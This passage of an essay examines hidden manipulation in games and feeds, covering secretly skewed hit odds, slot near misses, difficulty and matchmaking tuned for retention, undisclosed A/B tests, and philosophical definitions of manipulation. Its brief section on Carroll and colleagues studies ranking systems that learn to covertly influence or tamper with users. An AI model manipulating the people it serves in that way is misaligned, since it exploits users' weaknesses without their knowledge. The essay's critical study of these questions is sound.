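A game can show players one probability and use another. Several of Nintendo's Fire Emblem strategy games display the percentage chance that an attack will hit. The software draws two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and counts a hit if their average is below the displayed figure. Averages cluster around the middle, so an attack displayed at 80 percent hits 92 percent of the time, and one displayed at 20 percent hits 8 percent of the time. Many people treat 80 percent as nearly certain, so the altered odds may feel fairer to them than accurate ones. A player can detect the difference by counting hits, since about 92 of 100 attacks displayed at 80 percent would hit, which would rarely happen if the display were accurate.

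Slot machines can mislead players without stating any odds. Since the 1980s, many machines have picked each result with a random number generator and used the reels only to display it. Suppose each of three reels has 22 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. A player who assumes that every position is equally likely would put the chance of three jackpot symbols at 1 in 10,648. If the software draws from 64 numbers for each reel and assigns only one to the jackpot symbol, the chance is 1 in 262,144. The software can also increase the number of near misses, which are losing spins that look close to a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the line with the third just above it. If it assigns five numbers to each position next to a reel's jackpot symbol, that symbol will stop just above or below the line on 16 percent of spins, compared with 9 percent on an evenly weighted reel.

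Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much near misses prolong gambling. Near misses don't change what the machine pays, so an inspector who checked only the payouts would find nothing wrong.

### Games that adjust their own difficulty

Dynamic difficulty adjustment changes a game's difficulty during play according to how the player is doing. *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) describes the usual steps. The game tracks a few measures of performance, such as deaths or items collected, and compares them with a reference, ideally data from test players who enjoyed the game. If a typical player has 50 coins after five minutes and the current player has 35, the ratio is 0.7. The designer might treat any ratio below 0.8 as a sign that the game is too hard and have the next enemy drop a health potion.

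Sepulveda and colleagues say the biggest challenge is keeping the player from noticing the changes. They recommend making them between scenes, while the player's character is dead, or in places the player can't see, because awareness of a change affects the experience. The concealment is therefore deliberate, even when the only aim is to make the game more enjoyable.

Game companies can also set difficulty to serve a commercial target directly. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) describes a system that adjusts the difficulty of a level-based game to maximise how long a player stays in it. The researchers used it in several Electronic Arts (EA) games and observed up to 9 percent more engagement, with a neutral effect on revenue.

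A company that maximises playing time can end up making a game harder than most people would enjoy. In a hypothetical game with ten levels, players have a 5 percent chance of quitting each time they fail. If 90 percent of attempts succeed, players make about 11 attempts on average and nearly all of them finish the game. At 30 percent, they make 19 attempts and a third of them finish. At 10 percent, they make almost 22 attempts, but only about 2 percent finish. Real players would probably become more likely to quit with each failure, so a company has to find the most profitable difficulty by experiment.

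One such experiment favoured an easier game. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analysed a company's randomised trial on about 330,000 players of a mobile puzzle game similar to Candy Crush. All had passed level 20 but had recently played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. For about 42 percent of them, the software made the boards easier, by an amount it reset each day. The mildest adjustment made neighbouring pieces 20 percent more likely to share a colour. For people who had played five rounds or fewer in the past week, the increase was as much as 100 percent.

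The easier boards improved retention and raised spending, even though players had less need to buy help during a round. Every 20 levels the game stops players at a gate, where they must wait five days or pay about a dollar. Ascarza and colleagues found that players who had made more progress that day were more willing to pay, and the easier boards helped them make progress.

To keep players from leaving, the company secretly changed their odds. It is less clear whether players would object. Someone who finally clears a level may be glad of the help, but someone who paid for an aid on an ordinary board may resent that others got one free. The company also had a practical reason to keep the rule secret, because players who knew it could get easier boards by staying away for a few days.

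Players sued EA over its sports games, alleging that hidden difficulty adjustments made people think their teams were worse than they were, which led them to buy packs of new players (quoted in PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*). The plaintiffs dropped the case in early 2021. EA writes in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it had given them technical information and access to its engineers, and that the technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL". The withdrawal is good evidence for EA, because the plaintiffs would have had good reason to continue if the engineers' answers had helped them. EA's denial is also consistent with the 2017 paper, because the denial covers those three series and online multiplayer modes, while the paper concerns games with levels.

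### Pairing players so that they keep playing

In a game between people, the company can influence who wins by choosing the opponents. Most matchmaking systems pair people of similar skill, assuming that close games are the most enjoyable. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), short for engagement-optimised matchmaking, proposed pairing players to minimise churn instead. The paper was written by researchers at EA and two universities.

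For every possible pair of waiting players, the system first uses their skill ratings to estimate the chance of each result. It then predicts how likely each player is to stop playing after that result, given their recent matches. The cost of pairing players i and j is the sum of their expected churn risks:

cost(i, j) = Σ P(o) × [cᵢ(o) + cⱼ(o)]

Here o is a possible result (a win, a loss or a draw for player i), P(o) is its probability, and cᵢ(o) and cⱼ(o) are the two players' churn risks after it. The system finds the set of pairs with the lowest total expected churn. The opponent's skill affects a player's churn risk only by changing the probability of each result.

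The table shows how the share of players who stopped playing an EA game for at least seven days varied with their recent results.

| Last two matches | Stop after winning the next | Stop after losing the next |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses | about 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Two wins | 3.7% | 4.9% |

Suppose the system pairs someone who has lost twice in a row with someone who has won twice in a row, and draws are impossible. If the player on the losing streak wins, the two players' churn risks add up to 2.7 + 4.9 = 7.6 percent. If the other player wins, the total is 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8 percent. The system therefore favours a win for the player on the losing streak. It can't guarantee that result, but it can look for an opponent whom that player will probably beat.

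When more people are waiting, the system can replace fair matches with unfair ones. If two strong players have each lost twice and two weak players have each won twice, skill matching pairs strong with strong and weak with weak. One strong player must win and the other must lose, so their risks of quitting add up to 2.7 + 5.1 = 7.8 percent. The weak pair adds 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6 percent, for a total of 16.4 percent. If each strong player instead faces a weak one and wins 80 percent of the time, the expected total is 0.8 × 7.6 + 0.2 × 8.8 = 7.84 percent per match, or 15.68 percent for both matches. The system would choose these lopsided matches, and about 72 fewer people would quit for every 10,000 such groups of four.

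If the strong players had won twice and the weak ones had lost twice, lopsided matches would raise the total to 17.12 percent, so the same system would choose the fair matches. A player would see some even games and some uneven ones, with no obvious rule behind them.

Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues also worked out when skill matching is the best policy. If churn depends only on the next result, and a draw leads to less churn across the two players than a win and a loss, the system should try to produce draws, which should be more common between equal opponents. In the EA game, however, about 20 percent of matches were draws regardless of the skill gap, so pairing equal players would have gained almost nothing from draws.

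The researchers tested their method in a simulation based on 36.9 million one-on-one matches from the first half of 2016. They drew pools of 100 to 500 players, paired them by different methods, and counted how many would play again within eight hours, rather than the seven days used in the table. In pools of 500, an average of 261.19 players per round would play again under engagement-optimised matchmaking, compared with 259.24 under skill matching. Across pools of 200 to 500, the gain averaged 0.7 percent.

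In pools of 100 players, the new method kept 51.90 players on average, slightly fewer than the 52.52 kept by skill matching. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues suggest that randomness matters more in small pools. But they averaged 10,000 rounds, and if players quit independently of each other, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.07 players. The shortfall is odd because the new method paired players using the same churn model that determined who quit, so it should have had an advantage in a pool of any size.

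The simulation shows that EA's researchers had considered how to pair players this way and had the data to try it, but not that EA ever did so with real players. The researchers also noted that the system could maximise spending instead of play.

### What a longer view adds

Matchmaking based only on the next result may not account for what happens later. Mingliu Chen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei studied this problem in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (*Management Science*, 2026).

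Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei's simplest model has two skill levels. Strong players always beat weak ones, equal players each win half the time, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits. If every match is even, players who won their last match can expect to play five more after the next one, while those who lost can expect three.

For example, in even matches, a strong player who has just lost can expect 3 more matches and a weak player who has just won can expect 5, for a total of 8. If the system instead pairs them with each other once, the strong player wins and the weak player keeps playing after a first loss. Counting the unfair match, the strong player can now expect 1 + 5 = 6 matches and the weak player 1 + 3 = 4, so the company's total rises by two to 10. The strong player's expected play doubles, while the weak player loses a match they might have won and will probably leave sooner.

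The best policy in this model repeats that trade. It matches as many safe low-skilled players as possible with high-skilled players who are one loss from leaving, according to an earlier summary in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022). In *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Lei maintains that good policies can extend play "without sacrificing overall balance". That may be true on average, but weak players in the simple model would still face stronger opponents.

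The researchers then fitted a more detailed model to 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess. The best policy raised engagement by 4 to 6 percent over skill matching. Alternatively, the site could use the policy to reduce the percentage of artificial opponents by 3 percent, much less than the 15 percent reduction in the 2022 summary. Random pairing did worse than skill matching with every mix of players they tried, whereas the two were about equal in EA's simulation.

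In the EA paper, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues calculated that a gain of 0.7 percent per round would grow to 15 percent over 20 rounds, since 1.007²⁰ is about 1.15. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei also corrected the idea that this gain could compound forever. They proved that the total benefit is finite in their model, because every player eventually hits a losing streak and leaves.

Like EA's result, the Lichess figure comes from a model, and nobody played under the new policy. The model assumes that skill stays fixed and that only recent results affect whether people leave. It therefore leaves out people quitting because they suspect the site arranges their losses, an omission that could matter a good deal if players found out.

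Records of real play partly support the idea that fair matches aren't always the best at keeping players. *Match experiences affect interest*, a study of 42 days of server logs from a competitive game, found that weaker opponents reduced churn more than even matches did, and that consecutive wins could increase churn. In EA's table, churn risk is likewise higher after a third straight win than after a win that ends a losing streak.

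Developers have tested other matchmaking systems on live games, but with fairness as a main goal. *CUPID* (2024) describes a system for team battles designed to make matches fairer and give players the positions they wanted. In a live test, players also fought more battles. *CHAMP* (2026) describes a newer system that its developers compared with CUPID for more than 30 days, on tens of millions of players. They measured how often one team fell far behind in gold or kills, and this happened less often with the new system. Fairness and more play can therefore go together, so a company that wants more play may sincerely pursue fairness as a means to it.

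### Activision's undisclosed experiment

Activision, which publishes the Call of Duty shooting games, defends skill matching partly on these grounds. *Matchmaking Series* (2024), its white paper on the role of skill, says the company can't measure fun directly and relies instead on how long people keep playing, how often they quit matches, surveys and match results. Its matchmaker gives more weight to a good connection and a short wait than to skill.

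In early 2024 Activision loosened skill matching for half of the North American players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III and left it unchanged for the other half. This was an ordinary A/B test, and VGC's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024) reports that Activision ran it without informing players. According to the company's white paper, it had run similar tests at various times over the previous five years.

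After a month, Activision divided players into ten equal groups by skill. The number returning within 14 days fell significantly for 90 percent of players and rose only for the most skilled tenth. The rate of quitting mid-match rose significantly for 80 percent of players and fell meaningfully only for the top tenth. One-sided matches became more common at every skill level.

The 80 percent figure for quitting is the share of players among whom quitting became more common, and it doesn't measure how much more they quit. Press accounts misreported it. GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* reports that the quit rate rose by 80 percent, and TechRadar's *Modern Warfare 3 players are less likely to play the game* reports that the share of players who quit rose to 80 percent. Activision concedes that the effect on returning players "may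 appear small" but argues that it would compound. The summary on the game's own site is also imprecise. Call of Duty (2024) reports that 90 percent of players in the test group "did not return at a higher rate" than the control group, which would also be true if nothing had changed.

The test secretly altered people's matches, but it made them play less, so it wasn't an attempt to prolong use. Activision did learn from it which setting keeps more people playing. The company also tried tighter skill matching, which reduced quitting for 90 percent of players but gave the best players a worse experience, and it decided against the change. That decision suggests Activision wasn't simply minimising quits, though it may have had commercial reasons to please its most skilled players.

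Activision predicted in the white paper that removing skill from matchmaking would make the player population "erode rapidly" within a few months. It has since reduced the role of skill somewhat, and *Call of Duty is further reducing skill-based matchmaking* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports another reduction in Black Ops 7. But Modern Warfare 4 launched in October 2026 with no playlist that ignores skill, according to *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Doesn't Have Open Matchmaking Playlist* (Highton, 2026). Player retention data for each game would help check Activision's prediction, although the games differ in many other ways.

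### How games and feeds compare

| | What the company alters | What the user sees | Standard of fairness | How a user could test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed odds | The chance of success | The stated chance and each result | The stated chance | Count the results |
| Slot near misses | Which losing symbols appear | The symbols and the payout | Rules on payouts, but no obvious rate of near misses | Record many spins and count near misses |
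| Difficulty adjustment | How hard a level is | Whether they pass | None, unless the game promises everyone the same level | Compare success rates on different accounts |
| Matchmaking | The opponents | The opponents, the score and the result | Even odds, where the game promises them | Track wins, including wins after streaks |
| Ranked feed | Which posts appear and in what order | The finished list, without the posts left out | None that everyone accepts | Compare it with a time-ordered feed or other accounts |

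A promise of even odds gives players something exact to test. Suppose a game promises even matches but a player actually wins 60 percent of the time. With the same targets as in the audits of feeds (a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), the number of matches needed is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

The test needs about 194 independent matches on one account, which a keen player could finish in a few weeks without knowing anything about the software. No similar calculation is possible for a single feed, because nobody has promised that a certain share of it will be politics or posts by friends. An auditor has to pick a comparison first, and another auditor can reasonably pick a different one.

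Games of this kind also must have a loser. If a matchmaker gives one player an easier opponent, that opponent gets a harder match and so always has a direct reason to complain. A feed can move the same post up for a million readers at once without making any of them lose. The people who wrote the posts below it lose readers, but they rarely learn why.

### Whether players can see the cause

A player knows whether they won, while a reader doesn't know which posts are missing from a feed. But players can infer little from the result about what produced it, and they can easily mistake chance for design, so these differences don't necessarily make manipulation more visible in games.

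Activision points out that even with perfectly equal opponents, about 3 percent of players will lose all of any given five matches. Over 20 matches, the chance of at least one five-match losing streak is 25 percent, so a quarter of players would have a streak to complain about even if the system treated everyone identically.

Real interference can also be hard to spot. According to Activision, in a match between two teams of six players of average skill, replacing one player with someone better than 80 percent of the population gives that person's team a more than 70 percent chance of winning. The matchmaking system could form more than 800 quintillion different groups of 12 from a pool of 300 people, but players see only the group it picked, so they would not see that it had made a choice.

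A carefully designed matchmaker could pass even the test of 194 matches. Suppose it gives players a 60 percent chance of winning after two straight losses, a 40 percent chance after two straight wins, and even odds otherwise. Their overall win rate stays at 50 percent. To detect the manipulation, a player would have to think of counting how often a streak of at least two ends in the next match, which should be half the time if results are independent. Only about 45 percent of matches would follow such a streak, so the player would need about 430 matches.

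Finding that players get easier matches after losing streaks still wouldn't reveal why. After every match, Call of Duty updates each player's skill rating by comparing their performance with everyone else's in that match, whichever team won. Someone who loses twice while playing worse than usual will tend to get a lower rating and then weaker opponents, which improves their chance of winning. A system designed only for fairness could therefore end losing streaks in much the same way as one designed to keep people playing.

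Within days of Modern Warfare 4's launch, players complained that the company had "cranked" up skill matching. GAMINGbible's *Call of Duty devs slap back at players claiming Modern Warfare 4* (2026) reports that the developers rejected the charge. Players can see their own scores, but these don't show how strongly the matchmaker weighs skill. Settling the question would require the company's records of which other opponents were available, what result the system predicted for each, and whether it was set to choose a close match or the one most likely to bring people back.

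## Whether hidden ranking for engagement is wrong

Two matchmakers might pick the same opponent for a player, one to give them a close game and the other to stop them from quitting. Many people would object only to the second. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference in aim determines if an influence is manipulative, so feeds count as manipulative under some of their definitions but not others.

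Two invented cases illustrate the disagreement. In the first, a manager at a video app learns that clips ending on a cliffhanger keep tired people watching. The app starts tripling the scores of these clips after 11 p.m. for users whose records show they have trouble stopping. The manager wants longer sessions and tells staff to keep the boost secret.

In the second case, a social app tests two weights for predicted replies and keeps the higher one because more users stay. Nobody on the team asks why, but the higher weight works by drawing people into quarrels that many of them later regret. The app doesn't publish its weights.

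### Influence that people can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Strictly, only covertness is essential to manipulation. Exploiting a weakness is the means, and close targeting makes the practice more worrying. The three philosophers also think someone must intend the influence to be covert.

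The boost fits this definition well. A viewer at midnight can tell that the next clip is tempting, but not that the app chose it because they find it hard to stop watching.

The weight is harder to judge, because people never know everything that affects their choices. The philosophers say that an influence is hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can normally rely on. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials want them to quit, even if they know nothing about the psychology. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, that guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. Users of the social app probably assume that the top post is there because the software expects it to interest them. They would be surprised to learn that it is there because they won't be able to resist replying.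 But the team didn't know this either, so it wasn't hiding anything, and the weight isn't manipulation on this definition.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that this view makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. If a viewer works out what the video app is doing, then on this view the app has only tried to manipulate them, even though the manager has done the same thing as when a viewer doesn't notice. Klenk adds that the view suggests victims are partly at fault for not noticing, and that it encourages governments to educate users when they should be restraining companies. Susser and his co-authors partly answer this objection by counting a practice as manipulative if a reasonable person would expect it to manipulate people, even if some of them see through it.

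### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting a person's psychological levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals.

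The relevant ideals are those the influencer holds for the other person. Noggle models this on lying, since a liar says what they believe to be false, even if it is true. The same technique can therefore be manipulative or harmless. Describing a famine vividly so that a listener gives it the weight it deserves is moral persuasion, but stirring up the same feelings to distract the listener from something more important is manipulation.

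On this account, the boost is manipulative if the manager thinks viewers ought to go to bed. The boost is meant to make their desire for another clip stronger than their judgment that they should stop. Announcing it wouldn't help, because Noggle counts open temptation as manipulation and gives the example of Satan tempting Christ to turn stones into bread. If the manager sincerely believed another clip was just what a tired person needed, the boost would not be manipulative, though it might be wrong for other reasons. The weight isn't manipulative on this account, because nobody on the team was trying to make anyone angry.

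Noggle accepts that this makes manipulation hard to prove, because an accuser has to know what the influencer believed. It is even harder to prove when the influencer is a company. The engineer who wrote the boost may think cliffhangers are harmless while the manager knows they aren't, and the definition doesn't settle whose belief counts as the company's.

Noggle has since developed a broader theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes as the view that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Giving in against one's better judgment counts as a mistake, so the theory applies directly to the midnight viewer.

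### Influence that ignores people's reasons

In Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method shows the person any reason to do so. Applying this to a notification or a ranking rule means asking whether the company would have chosen it even if it gave users no reason to do what the company wanted.

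Both cases fail this test. The manager would have boosted any kind of clip that kept people watching. The social app's team wanted people to stay and chose the weight that kept them there, without checking whether they had found something worth staying for. The accounts differ most clearly on the social app case, because on Klenk's view the team manipulated its users even though it never intended the quarrels.

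Klenk accepts that the definition covers much ordinary selling, as well as parents who get small children to bed by whatever works. Klenk also accepts that, as a result, calling something manipulative no longer settles whether it is wrong. The definition would class almost any feed ranking that a company chose by retention alone as manipulative, including one that people loved. A company could avoid this by choosing weights partly according to whether users thought the posts were worth their time.

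### Manipulation by the software itself

These definitions were written mainly with people in mind. Carroll and colleagues use their four concepts (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) to ask whether a system can manipulate users when its designers didn't mean it to. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour can be understood as planning how to reach an objective. Intent in this sense describes how the system works, and they stress that it doesn't relieve designers of responsibility.

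The boost fits this framework poorly because the plan is the manager's and the software is just a tool. The weight fits better, because a ranker that earns a higher score for posts likely to draw replies has an incentive to promote provocative ones, and users don't know that it does. Intent is doubtful, since a model that only predicts replies to each post doesn't plan to change anyone. A system trained over a long horizon, like those in the simulations of user tampering, could come closer to having it.

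Whether the weight harmed users depends on what their outcomes are compared with. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition of harm, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Applying it here means comparing how users fared with how they would have fared under the lower weight. The company could have measured this difference in its own test if it had asked users.

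Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four concepts into a single definition. Without intent in the definition, a system would count as manipulative if it did something harmful once while trying out options at random. Including intent requires a way to measure it, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

| | Secret boost | Same boost, announced | Weight whose effect nobody examined |
|---|---|---|---|
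| Susser and colleagues | Manipulation, if it works unnoticed | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, because nobody meant to hide the influence |
| Noggle, 1996 account | Manipulation, if the manager thinks viewers should stop | Still manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Klenk | Manipulation | Still manipulation | Manipulation |
| Carroll and colleagues | Manipulation by a person using software | Persuasion if users accept it, coercion if they don't | Incentive and covertness present, intent doubtful, harm likely |

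### When nobody intended the influence

The last column matters most for real platforms, where software tries thousands of variations and keeps those that raise engagement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to such a system. One is that manipulation never needs intent, and another is that it does, so the software isn't manipulating anyone. Some philosophers take a middle position, that software manipulates in a looser sense or does something similar to manipulation. Others look for a lack of concern in how the system works, or blame the designers for taking too little care.

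Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues for a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intent. Suppose Instagram's software shows people extreme right-wing videos partly because the videos get them to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. On this view, that is manipulation even if no engineer wanted the software to show those videos. By contrast, someone whose looks distract a passer-by isn't manipulating them, because the passer-by's reaction isn't why the person looks that way.

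This test is useful because it depends on why a post is in the feed, which company records can sometimes show. The quarrels in the social app pass the test because the app kept the higher weight when it made people stay, and they stayed to argue. If Nikita Bier's account is right, X's missing data about mutual followers doesn't pass, because nobody chose that fault for its effect on users.

Blame is a separate matter. The social app's team could have found out about the quarrels by adding a few survey questions to its test. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, thinks a person who wants to get their way and is reckless about how they do it can be manipulating others on those grounds alone. This seems to describe a team that measures retention every day and never asks users whether they are glad they stayed.

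### When disclosure changes nothing

Klenk describes a moderate Republican, Marianne, who believes that Twitter's software favours posts that stir up strong feelings. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away from Twitter resenting the media and the left.

If manipulation has to be hidden, nobody has manipulated Marianne. Susser and his co-authors would compare her to someone who shouldn't drink but whose friends parade fine martinis in front of them. A person who gives in knows what is happening, so the decision is still their own, even if it is a bad one. Noggle and Klenk, however, both allow that open influence can be manipulative. Klenk cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them.

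The dispute affects what a company has to do to fix the problem. X now publishes its engagement weights, so a determined user can learn that a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a like. If hiddenness is the whole problem, publishing the weights largely solves it. If the problem is that the feed exploits people's weaknesses or ignores their reasons, the company also has to change the ranking. Few people would be satisfied by a notice saying that the feed shows them cliffhangers at midnight because they can't stop, so Marianne's case suggests that the second view is closer to what people worry about.

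### Why manipulation would be wrong

Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. A common view is that there is normally a moral reason against it, which a good enough purpose can outweigh. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for that reason. The first, from Kant, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, meaning their ability to run their own lives. The second is that manipulation tends to leave people worse off, because an outsider who takes over their choices usually knows less than they do about what is good for them.

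Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, challenge the argument from autonomy. They argue that a person can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated, so critics need evidence that a given technology reduces autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and points out that a manipulator normally relies on the other person to make a choice. A viewer whose feed is ranked for engagement, for example, can still choose to stop watching.

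Companies and their critics disagree mainly about whether a video app knows what is good for its users, not just what they will click. The argument from welfare seems at first not to apply to platforms because an app has years of records about a user and may predict the next click better than the user can.

### Whether staying shows that people want to stay

The best argument for the companies is that people choose to use their products. Users can easily switch to other free apps, so their repeated return is better evidence of what they want than any survey. People may tell a researcher that they want documentaries and then watch comedy, and it is condescending to assume that the survey answer is their real preference. On this view, engagement weights give people more of what they have shown they like, and a company doesn't need to explain them, just as a chef doesn't need to share recipes.

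In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, first published in 2022, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan use a model to show how this argument can fail. The user in the model has an impulsive side, which takes the next tempting item, and a reflective side, which cares about whether the session is worth the time. The platform can observe only what the user does, and both sides produce the same clicks, so it can misjudge what users want even if its operators sincerely want to make them better off.

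A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose a viewer would like to stop once nothing worth watching is left, but each clip from then on has a probability p of being tempting enough to keep them for one more. On average they watch this many unwanted clips:

p / (1 − p)

One feed offers ten clips worth watching and has a p of 0.5, so the viewer watches 11 clips and wastes one. A second feed offers six good clips and has a p of 0.9, so the viewer watches 15 and wastes nine. A company that counts clips watched will choose the second feed. A feed with 14 good clips and a p of 0.5 would also reach 15, so the company can't tell this excellent feed from the bad one by the count alone.

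The model shows that engagement can mislead, but not how often. The best evidence on that comes from *Digital Addiction*, a 2022 paper by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. Some participants got an app that let them set daily limits on their future use. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet they cut their use of social media, browsers and YouTube by about 16 percent over 12 weeks. Someone who wanted all of their screen time would have had no reason to set limits.

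The economists paid another group to use these apps less for about three weeks. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that people had been using the apps partly out of habit. The economists combined the results in a model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on social media, that would be about 37 minutes.

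The 31 percent depends on the model's assumptions, and people who sign up for a study of screen time may be unusually worried about theirs. The experiment also measured use of whole apps, so the figure doesn't show how much ranking contributes. Notifications, endless scrolling and boredom could explain much of the unwanted time. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that time spent reliably shows what people want. People apparently don't regret the other 69 percent of their use, at least for reasons of self-control.

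People may also stay because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, studied this in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The average TikTok user wanted $59 to give up the app for four weeks if other students kept using it, and the average Instagram user wanted $47. But users would on average have paid $28 for a plan that took them and their fellow students off TikTok together, and $10 for the same plan on Instagram.

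The same people gave both answers, so the $59 alone doesn't show that TikTok makes its users much better off. They stay because they fear missing out, which could also happen on an app with an honest time-ordered feed. These results undermine the argument that staying on an app amounts to approval, but they don't show that anyone has manipulated the ranking.

### Other arguments for the companies

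Every feed has to put some post first and give each ranking signal some weight, even if that weight is zero. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how a choice is presented, make the same point about cafeterias, where some food has to go at eye level. So it may seem unfair to accuse a company of manipulation for picking one order when any other order would also have influenced people.

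The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for the interview. The push isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, the need to give replies some weight in a ranking doesn't justify picking the weight that best exploits people's tempers.

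Another argument is that people often dislike changes that are good for them. When Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, hundreds of thousands of users joined protest groups, but the feed later became the centre of the product. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos reduced viewing at first but increased it later. If companies had to drop every change that users would at first object to, feeds might never improve.

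That is a good reason not to treat the first reaction as final. It is a weaker reason for secrecy, because Facebook made its change openly, added privacy controls after the protests, and kept its users. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of a change. A company can't ask the second question if it keeps the change hidden. They also admit that a company has a conflict of interest here, since some of its users would ask for less Facebook.

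Secrecy also makes rankings harder for spammers to exploit, which is a good argument for it. If the video app announced its boost, creators would end their videos on cliffhangers. X, which publishes its ranking weights, has had to add a penalty for posts that try to solicit replies.

The argument that secrecy stops spammers from gaming the ranking justifies less secrecy than companies tend to use it to defend. A company could tell users that the feed changes at night to keep them watching, without revealing the exact multiplier, and this would give spammers little help. The argument also doesn't justify hiding a boost for one named account, such as Elon Musk's, because spammers can't use that boost. Companies could also show the sensitive details to independent auditors, who have no posts to promote.

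### Consent to experiments

Companies learn which ranking weights keep people on a service by testing different weights on users who don't know about the test. The argument over whether such tests need consent broke out in June 2014, when Facebook's researchers published their experiment on the moods of nearly 700,000 people. Facebook said that users had agreed to its data policy when they signed up. Forbes then reported that the company had added the word "research" to that policy in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

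In the United States, an ethics board normally reviews academic research. Cornell University, where one author worked, decided that its board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researcher had seen only the results. The journal later published a statement of concern, saying that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the usual federal rules, but that its methods may not have fully respected informed consent or the right to opt out.

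Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, defended the experiment. She argued that Facebook changes its feed all the time, and nobody demands consent when it makes a change for everyone. If neither version is objectionable, she reasoned, giving each to half the users and learning from the result can hardly be worse than guessing. But in 16 studies published in 2019, Meyer, Heck and colleagues found that many people objected to a randomised comparison of two policies even though they would have accepted either policy for everyone.

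This is a good defence of most tests, such as one comparing two reasonable weights on photos. But it depends on both versions being acceptable, which was doubtful in the mood experiment. Facebook deliberately gave some people a gloomier feed to see whether they would become gloomier. It had no way of knowing which of them were depressed. The effects were tiny, but Facebook ran the test because it didn't know that in advance.

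Users who agree to use a ranked feed are best understood as agreeing to the sort of changes they would expect. That agreement plausibly covers a test of whether people prefer more photos, but it does not cover a test of whether a feed can keep people with poor self-control up past midnight, however the terms of service describe "research".

### Deception that helps the user

Some hidden design helps users. In a 2013 paper, *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan argue that designers should study deception that benefits the user as well as the developer. One of their examples is a 1960s telephone exchange that put callers through to a wrong number when its equipment failed to connect a call properly. Callers assumed that they had misdialled and tried again, which was less troubling than learning that the telephone system had broken down.

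Similarly, suppose an app detects that a user recovering from an eating disorder keeps pausing on diet videos, and it shows fewer of them without saying so. A notice explaining the change might hurt the user and draw attention to the subject they are trying to avoid. Most people would probably forgive not being told, and many would be grateful.

Massimo Renzo, whose view the encyclopedia discusses, argues that someone who manipulates others for their own good still imposes an end on them. An app could avoid this by asking all its users once, in general terms, whether they want it to hold back material that seems to be hurting them. It could then do so for those who agree, without notifying them each time.

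The larger difficulty is that the company itself judges whether its hidden ranking is benevolent. It can measure its own gain to a hundredth of a percent but may be guessing at the user's benefit. If the diet videos also happened to make people leave the app, the company would have removed them anyway, so it would sacrifice nothing by calling the removal benevolent. Cases where helping the user reduces engagement are more revealing. By that standard, the midnight boost has no claim to benevolence.

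### Whether players accept what readers don't

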